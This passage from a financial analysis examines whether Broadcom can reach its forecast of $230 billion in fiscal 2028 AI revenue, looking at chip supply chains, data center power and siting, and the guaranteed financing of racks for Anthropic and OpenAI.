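At that pace, the successor would reach high volume around the end of fiscal 2028. It would contribute little to that year's revenue, and OpenAI would need Jalapeño for most of its 5 gigawatts.

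The successor will probably move faster than that, because OpenAI may be able to reuse much of the software and rack development it had to do from scratch for Jalapeño. Nvidia's Rubin took about ten months from tape-out to reach its first customers. If the successor matched that, customer-ready systems would arrive around September 2027, leaving all of fiscal 2028 to build up production.

### What a late successor would cost Broadcom

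If Jalapeño supplied 3.1 gigawatts in fiscal 2028 and its successor shipped nothing that year, Broadcom would lose 1.9 gigawatts of sales. At $11.5 billion per gigawatt, that is about $22 billion, or just under a tenth of the $230 billion forecast. If half of the successor's shipments were due in the last quarter, a three-month delay would push about $11 billion into fiscal 2029.

OpenAI could avoid some of this by ordering more Jalapeño chips. With Broadcom's usual lead time of six months to a year, it would have to order them between August 2027 and February 2028 to receive them by August 2028. If the successor is developed as quickly as Jalapeño was, OpenAI would have samples of it by then and would probably know about any serious design fault. But it might discover problems that appear only in qualification or early production too late to get more Jalapeño chips before Broadcom's fiscal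 year ended.

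## Whether the chips can be made and the sites made ready

Broadcom can reach $230 billion in fiscal 2028 only if its suppliers make enough chips and its customers have powered buildings ready for them. The evidence is stronger for the chips than for the buildings. By May 2026 Broadcom had signed binding purchase commitments worth $128 billion, almost all for fiscal 2027 and 2028. Customers and their landlords control the buildings, and Tan did not say on the September call which buildings would house OpenAI's 5 gigawatts.

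### From wafer to rack

TSMC usually makes an XPU's processor, while a memory company makes the HBM by stacking thin memory chips and wiring them together vertically. TSMC's packaging process, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), places the processor and the HBM side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with very fine wiring. The interposer then goes onto the substrate, which connects the interposer's fine wiring to the coarser wiring of a circuit board. A contract manufacturer puts the boards into racks with networking, power and cooling.

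The times in the table are rough industry norms, not Broadcom's own figures. They don't include the wait for a production slot, which can be much longer when factories are full.

| Step | Main suppliers | Typical production time |
|---|---|---|
| Processor wafer | TSMC | Three to five months |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | About six months |
| Substrate | Ibiden, Unimicron and others; Broadcom plans its own from fiscal 2027 | Two to three months |
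| Packaging and testing | TSMC and specialist packaging companies | One to two months |
| Boards and racks | Celestica, for Jalapeño | Several weeks |

Suppliers can make the processor, HBM and substrate at the same time, so a packaged chip takes about seven or eight months. That fits Tan's estimate of six months to a year from order to delivery. For a chip to ship in October 2028, suppliers have to start making its memory by about March 2028. A factory that opens after that spring can contribute little to the fiscal 2028 forecast.

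Broadcom needs all of these parts in matching numbers. If it has wafers for a million processors but HBM for only 800,000, it can ship 800,000.

### What "secured" means

Tan said on the September call that Broadcom had "secured the supply" for both the $115 billion and the $230 billion, but he did not say how. A chip company can reserve factory capacity, though both sides may still be free to change the amount. It can also pay in advance, which gives the supplier money to expand, or sign a contract that obliges it to buy a fixed quantity.

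Broadcom's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report for the quarter that ended on 3 May, lists $128.1 billion of purchase commitments. The total includes only legally binding contracts that set a fixed or minimum quantity, price terms and approximate timing. It excludes agreements that Broadcom could cancel without a penalty.

These large commitments are new. In the third quarter of 2025, Broadcom had only $103 million in purchase commitments due in 2026, according to OpenCapital's *Purchase Commitments*. That figure understates what Broadcom was buying, because it leaves out contracts with a year or less to run, but it shows that Broadcom had made almost no binding commitments that far ahead.

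The table compares the commitments with a rough estimate of what the forecast AI products would cost to make. The estimate puts costs at about 33% of revenue, based on the semiconductor division's 67% gross margin in the August quarter.

| Fiscal year | Purchase commitments on 3 May 2026 | Estimated cost of forecast AI products |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $55.2 billion | $38 billion |
| 2028 | $72.9 billion | $76 billion |
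| Both years | $128.1 billion | $114 billion |

By this estimate, Broadcom's purchase commitments four months before Tan gave the forecast covered roughly everything it needed. That supports his claim well, but the commitments probably covered somewhat less. In June, Broadcom arranged for an investor to take over some of its agreements to buy AI racks, and the May total may include those racks. If it includes $35 billion for them, the size of the first financing deal, about $93 billion would remain, or roughly 80% of the estimated cost. Broadcom may have signed more contracts since.

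Broadcom also describes the purchases as "primarily inventory" without dividing the total into wafers, memory and substrates, so outsiders can't check whether the quantities match. Because the definition covers what Broadcom owes its suppliers, the total doesn't show what TSMC or a memory company would owe Broadcom for delivering late.

Prepayments seem to play a much smaller part. Broadcom had $1.1 billion of prepaid expenses in May, about twice as much as six months earlier. It could have recorded long-term deposits elsewhere, but its other long-term assets totaled only $8 billion.

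These contracts make supply more certain but expose Broadcom if demand falls. The $128.1 billion is more than five times the $24 billion of cash it held in August. Its main protection is that customers have signed binding contracts too. In May, Broadcom had $164.6 billion of revenue still to come from firm multi-year contracts, including a new long-term one for custom accelerators. It expected to record about 70% of that, or about $115 billion, after May 2027, some of it from software. The $164.6 billion is the best public measure of how much customers must buy, though it excludes contracts of a year or less and those that customers can end at will.

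### TSMC has little to spare

TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, told customers on 4 December 2026 that the company had no more chips to offer, according to 東森美洲電視's *台積電鳳凰城P5動土* (2026). He was speaking at the groundbreaking for TSMC's fifth factory in Arizona, which Tan attended. SETN's *沒多餘晶圓了！魏哲家點名3大設備商高層「台積電晶圓不夠去找他們要」* (2026) reported that Wei blamed the shortage on late deliveries from the equipment makers ASML, Applied Materials and Lam Research, and joked that anyone short of wafers should ask them.

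TSMC is full partly because customers such as Broadcom have already booked its capacity, so the lack of spare capacity doesn't contradict Tan. At a panel in Singapore in October, Tan said that Broadcom was overcoming its shortages of wafers and memory and that capital would be its biggest constraint, according to KSL's *Broadcom CEO says biggest hurdle in AI-fuelled tech growth is capital*. But Wei's remarks make it less likely that Broadcom can get enough extra wafers to raise its forecast. They also suggest that late equipment could delay the chips Broadcom has already booked, if TSMC counted unfinished production lines when it promised them.

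TSMC's factories in Arizona show how long it takes to add chipmaking capacity. TSMC announced the first factory in 2020, and that factory was still increasing production in July 2026, according to Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). The second was due to receive its equipment in the last quarter of 2026 and the third in September 2027. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) gives the second half of 2027 as the target for volume production of advanced 3-nanometer chips at the second factory.

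TSMC therefore expects to take 7 to 14 months to go from installing equipment to volume production. At that pace, the third factory would reach volume production between April and November 2028, too late for most of the chips that Broadcom could sell in fiscal 2028. The second factory could help, though TSMC has many other customers for it. The fifth has no public production date.

Packaging is a separate limit. TrendForce's *Broadcom Targets $115B AI Revenue in FY27, Nearly 2X FY26* (2026) reported in September that TSMC was short of both advanced wafer and CoWoS packaging capacity. In December, EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026) said, without giving a source, that the pressure on both should last through 2027 and 2028. It also said Broadcom had identified shortages of circuit boards and optical parts.

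Broadcom is looking for a second manufacturer. In July it reached an agreement with Samsung on AI chips, reportedly worth $200 billion through 2030. *Samsung Wins $200 Billion Broadcom Contract For 2nm AI Chips* (Leong, 2026) calls it a contract, but TrendForce describes it as a memorandum of understanding, which normally records what two companies intend to do without binding them to it. If TrendForce is right, Broadcom should not yet count on the full $200 billion.

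Samsung is also a poor backup for a chip that TSMC already makes. Each manufacturer has its own rules for laying out circuits, so Broadcom would have to redo much of the physical design and test the chip again. With the successor to Jalapeño already close to tape-out in September, Samsung is more likely to matter for later chips.

### The Singapore substrate plant

Tan said a shortage of substrates had led Broadcom to build its own capacity in Singapore. The plant is due to start production in fiscal 2027, and Tan said it would address "a key part of our supply bottlenecks". Kawwas told analysts that production would begin "shortly".

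Big AI chips need unusually large substrates, the boards beneath the processor and its HBM, because the two sit side by side. A substrate must also stay flat when it gets hot and have many layers of accurate wiring, and a fault in one layer can ruin it. Specialist companies make most substrates. Broadcom's own plant would let it rely less on those companies and decide which customer's chips get the substrates it makes.

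The Singapore plans may also help with packaging. Powertech, a Taiwanese packaging company, plans to invest $400 million in a joint venture with Broadcom there, according to TrendForce. The venture will work on redistribution layers, the fine wiring that carries signals from a small chip to a wider area. Manufacturers can build these layers on large rectangular panels, which hold more packages than a round wafer. If the method works for XPUs, it could replace some of the interposers that Broadcom now relies on TSMC for.

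On the September call, Blayne Curtis of Jefferies asked whether any XPU customer had decided to use the Singapore capacity, for substrates or as a replacement for interposers. Tan gave the start date but named no customer or chip. Broadcom also hasn't said how many substrates the plant will make.

Fiscal 2027 runs until 31 October 2027. If production began early in that fiscal year, Broadcom would have time to find defects and get customers' approval before its big increase in fiscal 2028, but a start in the autumn of 2027 would leave only a few months. Tan may also have counted the plant's output in the supply he calls secured. If so, part of the forecast depends on a factory that had not begun production when he made it.

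Broadcom is also adding capacity to make the lasers that send data through optical fiber. Tan said demand for them was quickly outgrowing the industry's supply. Kawwas said Broadcom was more than tripling its capacity year over year at plants in the US and Singapore. The substrate and laser plants help explain why Broadcom expected to spend $1.4 billion on buildings and equipment in the November quarter, up from $532 million in the quarter before.

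### Memory for the chip and memory for the server

If OpenAI filled its 5 gigawatts with Jalapeño, the roughly 4 million chips would need 864 million gigabytes of HBM. Each successor chip will probably use more memory, but OpenAI will probably need fewer of them.

Price matters almost as much as quantity. The memory for OpenAI's 5 gigawatts would cost about $15 billion at $17 a gigabyte, the price Rasgon and colleagues gave for the HBM in Nvidia's Rubin systems. At the $48 they expected in 2027, it would cost about $41 billion. That is more than half of all Broadcom's purchase commitments for fiscal 2028 and over 70% of the $58 billion that OpenAI's chips and networking might bring in.

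Broadcom could not keep anything like its current margin on those terms. It must either have agreed much lower prices or expect customers to pay more for their chips. Its purchase commitments include "price provisions", but these could be a fixed price or a formula that follows the market, so securing the memory doesn't guarantee the profit.

Customers also have to find their own system memory for the server processors that prepare and schedule work for the accelerators. This memory competes with HBM for factory space, because the same three companies dominate both markets and wafers used for HBM can't be used for ordinary memory. A shortage could leave OpenAI with racks it couldn't switch on, even if every Jalapeño chip arrived on time. Broadcom would already have been paid, or at least have recorded the sale, but OpenAI would have little reason to hurry its next order.

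### Why powered sites take years

Tan told Schneider that the readiness of land, power and buildings "dictates specific timing of when this capacity gets deployed". A company can put up a large data center building in roughly one to two years, but getting electricity to it often takes longer.

A data center developer first asks the local utility for a connection. The utility studies whether its lines and power plants can supply the site without overloading the network. It may then have to build a substation or new transmission lines, which need permits and land. The site also needs large transformers to bring the voltage down, switchgear to control and isolate the circuits, and backup power. Manufacturers make the biggest transformers to order, and buyers have commonly waited two years or more. Some developers install gas turbines to avoid waiting for the grid, but turbines also have long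 waiting lists and need air-pollution permits.

Work on the building and the power supply can overlap. Even so, a site due to open in mid-2028 that takes two years to build should have been under construction by mid-2026. This makes Tan's site checks more useful than a demand forecast. By September 2026, Broadcom should have been able to see foundations, equipment orders and grid agreements for much of the capacity planned for 2028. A site with none of these was unlikely to open in time.

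The later stages can still cause delays, because engineers have to connect the power, test the cooling and run the racks under load before customers can use them. Large sites usually open one building at a time, so a problem in the last building doesn't stop OpenAI from using the first.

### Where OpenAI could put 5 gigawatts

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the largest operating AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, had 946 megawatts of power for its computing equipment. OpenAI's 5 gigawatts would fill more than five such sites, so to deploy them within a year, OpenAI would have to open the equivalent of one about every ten weeks. Anthropic plans to deploy twice as much in the same period.

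If the 5 gigawatts count only the racks, OpenAI needs about 6.4 gigawatts in total, because Rasgon and colleagues estimated that racks use 78% of a site's power.

Much of OpenAI's planned capacity belongs to Stargate, its data center program with Oracle and SoftBank. In September 2025 the partners announced five new US sites, including ones in Shackelford and Milam counties in Texas, Doña Ana County in New Mexico, and Lordstown, Ohio. OpenAI put the program's total planned capacity at nearly 7 gigawatts. It added a Michigan site of more than 1 gigawatt the following month. The program's first site, in Abilene, Texas, was already running Nvidia hardware.

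Even if all of that capacity opened by the end of 2028, OpenAI could not use most of it for Jalapeño without displacing other chips. Its agreements with AMD and Broadcom total 16 gigawatts, twice what the Stargate sites announced by October 2025 would hold, so it also needs space from other companies.

Tan has named only one host for Jalapeño, Microsoft. He did not say how many of the chips Microsoft would take or where it would put them. The 2025 Stargate announcements, made months before OpenAI unveiled Jalapeño, did not assign it any site. A building designed for one type of rack can often take another, but the owner may have to change the cooling, power supply and network cables. OpenAI therefore needs to choose the chip long before a site opens.

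Tan probably has a list of sites that he has not made public. Outsiders can compare the 5 gigawatts with OpenAI's total plans, but without that list they can't follow the progress of the buildings that matter to Broadcom.

### Local opposition

On 3 November 2026, US voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states that would restrict construction. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution, the news organization Capital B reported.

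These votes threaten new sites more than sites under construction. A town that bans large data centers can stop a developer from getting a permit, but halting a project that already has one is usually harder. Most sites that can open in time for fiscal 2028 should already have their permits, so the direct effect on the $230 billion forecast is probably small.

Opposition could still do some damage before then. OpenAI may need permission to add buildings to a site, and utilities may need approval for new power lines or gas turbines. The votes would also leave fewer places to build a replacement if a site due in 2028 failed. The effect should be greater in 2029, when OpenAI plans to complete its 10 gigawatts of custom chips.

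### What a one-year site delay would do

Suppose OpenAI plans to open a 1-gigawatt site on 1 May 2028, but the utility finishes connecting it a year late. The site would hold about 800,000 Jalapeño chips, which would bring Broadcom $11.5 billion in revenue at the rate per gigawatt that its forecast implies.

Broadcom could still record the sale on time. The company says it recognizes revenue on most of its products when title and control pass to the customer in Penang, Malaysia, so a chip can count toward fiscal 2028 before it reaches a data center. Whether that happens depends on what OpenAI does with its order.

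| OpenAI's choice | Chips shipped in fiscal 2028 | Broadcom's fiscal 2028 revenue | OpenAI's usable compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the chips and stores them | No change | No change | Loses 1 gigawatt for a year |
| Postpones delivery for a year | 800,000 fewer | $11.5 billion lower | Loses 1 gigawatt for a year |
| Puts the chips in another site | No change | No change | Loses less, if the other site has spare room |

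Storing the chips would protect Broadcom's revenue for that year, but OpenAI would be paying for hardware that earns nothing while it becomes outdated. OpenAI might then use the stored chips before ordering more, which would move Broadcom's lost sales into fiscal 2029. OpenAI would have good reason to postpone delivery instead if its contract allowed it.

A postponed delivery would take about 5% off Broadcom's forecast AI revenue for fiscal 2028 and a little over $1 off its earnings per share. At Broadcom's current margin, the parts for that delivery would cost it about $3.8 billion, not much less than the $4.5 billion of inventory the whole company held in August. If OpenAI gave eight months' notice, Broadcom might be able to use the wafer capacity and HBM for another customer's chips. Once the parts had become Jalapeño chips, it would have to store them, and accounting rules would let it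 record the sale while they were in its own warehouse only under strict conditions.

Moving the chips to another site is best for both companies, but only if that site has free space and power. Otherwise Jalapeño would displace other chips, and OpenAI's total computing power would still be about a gigawatt lower than planned.

OpenAI would probably lose more from a delay than Broadcom. Tan told analysts that AI labs could earn $30 billion a year from each gigawatt they deploy. If he is right, a year's delay to one gigawatt could cost OpenAI up to $30 billion in sales that it might never recover. Broadcom would lose $11.5 billion that year but could still make the sale the next.

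Late chips would hurt Broadcom more than a late building. If OpenAI had a powered site ready and Jalapeño's successor was six months behind, OpenAI could fill the site with GPUs from AMD or Nvidia rather than leave it empty. Broadcom might then have to wait years for those GPUs to be replaced before it could sell XPUs for the same building.

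## Who pays for the chips

Anthropic and OpenAI account for about three-quarters of the capacity planned for 2028, and neither can pay for its share out of current income. Broadcom is helping both look for lenders and has guaranteed most of the debt financing Anthropic's first gigawatt.

### Why two of the six customers need outside money

A lab has to pay for AI hardware before the hardware earns anything. Investors put up $35 billion for Anthropic's first gigawatt. At that price, the 15 gigawatts that Anthropic and OpenAI plan for 2028 would cost $525 billion. According to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, 1.7 times OpenAI's. Together the two labs were taking in about $108 billion a year, which also has to cover their many other expenses.

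Thuener said on the September call that the AI XPV platform is meant to cover the gap between the labs' current cash flow and the large up-front investments they have to make. Tan compared the labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, to two geniuses in outer Mongolia who need to go to college. He told Arya that the other four customers are "financially secure, stable enough" to fund themselves. That is easy to believe of Google and Meta, which make large profits from advertising, but outsiders can't check it for the two customers Broadcom hasn't named.

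### How the June financing works

Apollo leads the platform and Blackstone's credit and insurance business backs it, according to Telecompaper's *Broadcom attracts USD 35 billion funding to advance 20 GW data centre*. The partners raise the money one deal at a time, and Thuener said the terms will vary with the lab and the investors. The $35 billion deal for Anthropic works like this:

1. On 8 June 2026 Apollo took over agreements to buy AI racks built around Broadcom's custom chips and to lease them to Anthropic, as Broadcom disclosed in its quarterly report for the period to 3 May.
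2. Atlas SP Partners, an Apollo business, raised the money through a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company that exists only to own these racks and owe this debt.
3. The SPV buys the racks and remains their owner.
4. Anthropic leases the racks for five years, and the SPV uses the rent to repay its lenders.
5. If Anthropic stops paying, the SPV can sell the racks. Broadcom makes up any shortfall for the senior lenders, who have the first claim on the money.

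李's *博通联手阿波罗、黑石打造350亿美元AI融资平台，Anthropic成首个大客户* relays the *Financial Times*' breakdown of the $35 billion. The article gives $600 million for the A1 notes, but the table uses $6 billion because the parts add up to about $35 billion only with that figure.

| Layer | Amount | Interest rate | Provider | Does Broadcom guarantee it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 notes (senior) | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government debt | Banks | Yes |
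| A2 notes (senior) | $24 billion | 5.75% | Institutional investors, including Apollo's insurer Athene | Yes |
| Junior debt | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Other lenders | No |
| Equity | $0.8 billion | None; the owner keeps what is left | Atlas SP Partners | No |

Broadcom doesn't have to wait five years for its money and can record the revenue once the SPV takes control of the hardware. Accounting rules normally treat this as a sale even if the seller guarantees part of the hardware's later value, but the seller must deduct the guarantee's estimated value from its revenue. Broadcom could therefore report $230 billion of AI revenue in fiscal 2028 and lose money on some of those chips in 2033.

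### What happens if Anthropic stops paying

Thuener calls Broadcom's promises "residual value guarantees", which cover part of the loss if hardware is worth less than an agreed amount at a later date. In its filing, Broadcom described the June promise as a backstop for Anthropic's lease payments. The descriptions are consistent because a missed payment triggers the promise, and the value of the racks largely determines how much it costs Broadcom.

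The amount at risk rises as the racks arrive and falls as Anthropic pays its rent. Broadcom put the maximum at $29 billion, and Thuener told Adair in September that the figure was still correct. The maximum is slightly below the $30 billion of senior debt, probably because Anthropic starts paying rent before the last racks arrive. If Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom could also take over the lease and look for another company to use the racks.

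Suppose Anthropic pays for two years and then stops. Assume that the guaranteed debt starts at $29 billion and falls by a fifth of that amount each year, so $17.4 billion remains. If the racks cost $35 billion and now sell for 30% of that, the sale raises $10.5 billion. Broadcom has to pay the remaining $6.9 billion. The junior lenders and Atlas get nothing from the sale.

The table repeats the calculation for other dates and resale prices. It leaves out unpaid interest and legal costs.

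| When Anthropic stops paying | Guaranteed debt remaining | Broadcom's loss if racks sell for 50% of cost | Loss at 30% | Loss at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As soon as all the racks are in place | $29 billion | $11.5 billion | $18.5 billion | $25.5 billion |
| After two years | $17.4 billion | None | $6.9 billion | $13.9 billion |
| After four years | $5.8 billion | None | None | $2.3 billion |

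A $6.9 billion loss would cancel roughly all of Broadcom's operating profit on a gigawatt of chips, assuming $11.5 billion of revenue per gigawatt and its current semiconductor margin.

A default would also tend to coincide with a low resale price, because Anthropic is most likely to stop paying if demand for AI falls, and other companies would then want fewer used TPUs. Google already runs TPUs and could still buy them. Jalapeño has no comparable second user, so the 10% column is a more sensible guide for OpenAI's chips.

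### Financing, exposure and expected loss

People often confuse three amounts in these deals. Financing is the total money investors provide, $35 billion in the June deal. Maximum exposure is the most Broadcom could have to pay, $29 billion. Expected loss also accounts for how likely a default is and how much the racks would sell for. If the two-year default above had a 10% chance and nothing else could go wrong, the expected loss would be about $700 million.

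Twenty gigawatts on the June terms would need $700 billion of financing, and the maximum exposures would add up to $580 billion. Broadcom would never owe that much at once, because Anthropic would be paying down the early deals while investors were still funding the later ones. Adair asked whether $29 billion was a fair guide for each future gigawatt, but Thuener said she couldn't give an overall maximum.

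A bank reportedly estimated that the financing could reach $370 billion and that Broadcom would lose $42 billion, or about 11% of it, in the worst case the bank modeled. But Broadcom would lose about $73 billion if the labs defaulted on all $370 billion on the terms of the two-year example. The bank must have assumed fewer defaults, higher resale prices or smaller guarantees.

### The $63 billion deal in October

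Broadcom's exposure has grown since the September call. On 26 October, Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) announced a second financing for Anthropic, covering hardware that Broadcom will start delivering in 2027. A new SPV will buy XPUs and networking from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic. The structure is much the same, though Apollo isn't among the lead partners and the announcement doesn't mention the XPV platform.

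The three banks are arranging the first-lien debt, which has first claim on the hardware. Blackstone is providing the committed part of the second-lien debt, which is repaid after the first-lien debt. Broadcom is providing residual value support equal to the full first-lien amount.

Broadcom didn't disclose that amount. If senior debt makes up the same share as in June, about 85%, the new guarantee is worth up to $54 billion and the two deals together expose Broadcom to as much as $83 billion. Broadcom had $24 billion of cash in August. Its free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, was $13.7 billion for the August quarter (Broadcom, 2026). At that rate, Broadcom would need about a year and a half to generate $83 billion.

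The announcement also doesn't give the capacity in gigawatts, but it ties the deal to Broadcom's earlier agreement with Anthropic, which covers about 3.5 gigawatts. If the $63 billion pays for Broadcom's hardware in all 3.5 gigawatts, the cost is $18 billion per gigawatt, which is closer to Tan's figure for revenue per gigawatt than to Rasgon's. At that rate, Broadcom's part of the 15 gigawatts planned for 2028 would cost $270 billion, and the labs would have to pay for the rest of the racks some other way. If the deal covers only part of the 3.5 gigawatts, the cost per gigawatt is higher.

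### Whether Broadcom is funding its own demand

Critics call arrangements like this circular financing. A supplier helps a customer raise money, the customer spends it on the supplier's products, and the supplier reports the sale as evidence of demand. Telecom equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent customers money in the late 1990s and took heavy losses when many of those customers failed.

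Thuener said that outside firms "independently underwrite and capitalize the assets" and that Broadcom doesn't provide the financing directly. She called any necessary guarantees "modest" and low-risk, arguing that the labs are becoming more profitable and the hardware will keep its value. She also said the platform serves demand that is "already locked in".

Outside banks and insurers are paying for the racks, so Broadcom isn't simply getting its own money back as revenue. Some investors have also taken on the risk that Anthropic won't pay, without protection from Broadcom. The junior lenders lent $4.5 billion at 8.5% interest, which suggests that they expect Anthropic to pay.

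Investors without Broadcom's guarantee provided only about 15% of the June money. The senior lenders don't have to judge Anthropic nearly as carefully, because Broadcom will pay if Anthropic doesn't and the racks don't cover the debt. 李 noted that this gives the senior notes roughly Broadcom's own credit quality. A guarantee covering 83% of a $35 billion deal is substantial, and so is one covering all the first-lien debt in a $63 billion deal.

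Broadcom may also lend to Anthropic by accepting notes for up to $42 billion of its fees, an amount separate from the $42 billion loss in the bank analysis. Rijo reported that the notes carry 9% interest. Broadcom might pass them on to investors, as it did with the June leases, or keep them and become a lender as well as a guarantor.

Broadcom's warnings to shareholders are more cautious than Thuener's comments. In its quarterly report, the company said that backstops and guarantees could "have a negative impact on our financial condition" and reduce its flexibility. It also said that, to support its strategy, it might take on more risk of customers defaulting.

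Demand can be real even when the financing is circular. Anthropic is using the hardware to serve paying customers, and its revenue is large. But when Broadcom guarantees the debt, a chip sale is weaker evidence that the customer can afford the chip than a sale to Google or Meta, which pay with their own money.

### How Anthropic's stock offering changes its position

Anthropic is a safer customer than it was in June. In November it raised $81 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, in the largest initial public offering ever (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). By 4 December its shares were about 45% above the offer price (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*), so it could probably sell more if it needed to.

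If Anthropic repays the full $35 billion over five years at an average interest rate of about 6%, it owes roughly $8.3 billion a year in rent on the first gigawatt. About half of the $81 billion offering would cover that rent for the whole lease, which makes it much less likely that Broadcom will have to pay on its $29 billion promise.

The offering would cover only a small part of what Anthropic plans. At $35 billion per gigawatt, its 15 gigawatts for 2027 and 2028 would cost $525 billion, and $81 billion is about 15% of that. Investors in the June deal provided the same share without Broadcom's guarantee. Anthropic could in theory put up the riskiest 15% itself and borrow the rest, but only if it spent the money on nothing else, and it has also committed $276 billion to cloud companies.

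### OpenAI's finances

OpenAI's position has weakened. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early December, as relayed by Landymore, that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below what the company had hoped for. Growth stopped suddenly, after revenue had risen by about 50% between the second and third quarters.

People inside the company mainly blamed the weak reception of GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released in November. Customers hadn't increased their spending as much as OpenAI had expected. Annualized revenue is also a projection based partly on customers' recent use of OpenAI's products, so it can fall quickly if they use less.

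The table compares OpenAI's earlier plans with the latest figures in 虎嗅网's article. The article doesn't give the original forecast for cash use, but says the new one is 80% higher.

| Measure | Earlier plan | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue | $70 billion or more by the end of 2026 | About $50 billion at the end of November |
| Cash use in 2026 | About $25 billion (inferred) | $45 billion |
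| Current funding round | $30 billion | $20 billion, with about $11 billion raised by 6 November |

OpenAI expects to use another $40 billion of cash in 2027. The $20 billion from the funding round, if OpenAI completes it, would cover only half of that. The rest would have to come from existing cash, new loans or a stock market listing, which OpenAI is preparing for the first half of 2027. Its operating loss in the latest quarter was $13.5 billion, more than Anthropic has lost in its history.

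ChatGPT has passed 100 million paying users. OpenAI's annualized advertising revenue has risen from $2 billion to $3 billion, but advertising is still only about 6% of the company's revenue. An OpenAI spokesman told the *Journal* that advertising was growing rapidly and that the company was finding new business in areas such as cybersecurity.

OpenAI's plans with AMD and Broadcom total 16 gigawatts, which would cost $560 billion at $35 billion per gigawatt. If OpenAI leased the 6.3 gigawatts of Broadcom hardware planned for 2027 and 2028 on terms like Anthropic's, it would owe about $52 billion a year in rent by the end of 2028, slightly more than its current annual revenue.

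The rent would rise gradually and add little to OpenAI's costs before 2028, because most of the 2027 chips are due late in the year. This gives OpenAI a year or more to start growing again. It also means Broadcom could ship the chips and record the revenue before anyone knows whether OpenAI can keep paying for them.

### Can OpenAI earn $30 billion per gigawatt?

Tan justifies financing the labs by arguing that each gigawatt could bring a lab $30 billion of revenue a year. The lab would pay $8.3 billion of that in rent and might spend $2 billion to $3 billion on buildings and electricity, which would leave about $19 billion for staff, research and profit.

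OpenAI has earned much less than that. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2025 and annualized revenue of more than $20 billion. That is about $10.5 billion per gigawatt. Her figures for 2023 and 2024 both work out to $10 billion per gigawatt, so the ratio barely changed from 2023 to 2025.

OpenAI's revenue per gigawatt has probably risen since 2025, but not to $30 billion. At Tan's rate, OpenAI would need only 1.7 gigawatts to produce its current $50 billion in revenue, which is less capacity than it had in 2025. If its capacity has doubled since then, it now earns about $13 billion per gigawatt.

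At an average of $13 billion, OpenAI could just about cover the $10 billion to $11 billion a year that a leased gigawatt would cost, with little left for anything else. Jalapeño could earn more than this average because it only does inference, whereas OpenAI uses much of its computing power to train models and run experiments, which don't bring in money directly. But OpenAI still has to pay for training and research from the same revenue, and it gives many of its answers to people who use ChatGPT for free.

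Tan said the labs "could achieve" $30 billion, so he may have been describing their potential. The $30 billion figure is a poor basis for deciding how much debt OpenAI can carry today.

### Financing for Jalapeño

As of early December 2026, neither Broadcom nor OpenAI appears to have announced completed financing for Jalapeño. Thuener had no new guarantees to announce in September. On 8 October, Scott (2026) reported in the *Foreign Policy Journal* that Broadcom had spent recent weeks trying to arrange more than $50 billion for the chip it is developing with OpenAI. The $63 billion deal later that month was only for Anthropic.

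Before that, Broadcom was reportedly seeking up to $100 billion of debt for an AI chip deal, according to Deutscher's August article, *Broadcom reportedly seeking up to $100B in debt financing for AI chip* (2026).

The $50 billion would roughly pay for OpenAI's first 1.3 gigawatts, which would cost about $46 billion at Anthropic's price, but almost none of the 5 gigawatts planned for 2028. A deal in the first half of 2027 would still be early enough for the chips due late that year. The financing for 2028 would have to follow soon afterward because Broadcom's lead times are long.

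OpenAI's flat revenue will make lenders harder to convince, especially those without a guarantee. They would want a higher interest rate or a smaller share of the deal, and Broadcom would have to guarantee more. If it guaranteed 83% of a $50 billion deal, as it did in June, its maximum exposure would rise by about $41 billion to roughly $124 billion.

Broadcom could also finance the chips itself by letting OpenAI pay over several years. It could still record the sales in fiscal 2028 as long as it considered payment probable. OpenAI's 5 gigawatts would bring in about $58 billion at $11.5 billion per gigawatt. Broadcom's free cash flow was running at about $55 billion a year in August and should grow if its forecast is right. Broadcom could then reach $230 billion without outside investors for Jalapeño, but it would have to wait for about a quarter of that revenue and bear most of the loss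 if OpenAI couldn't pay.
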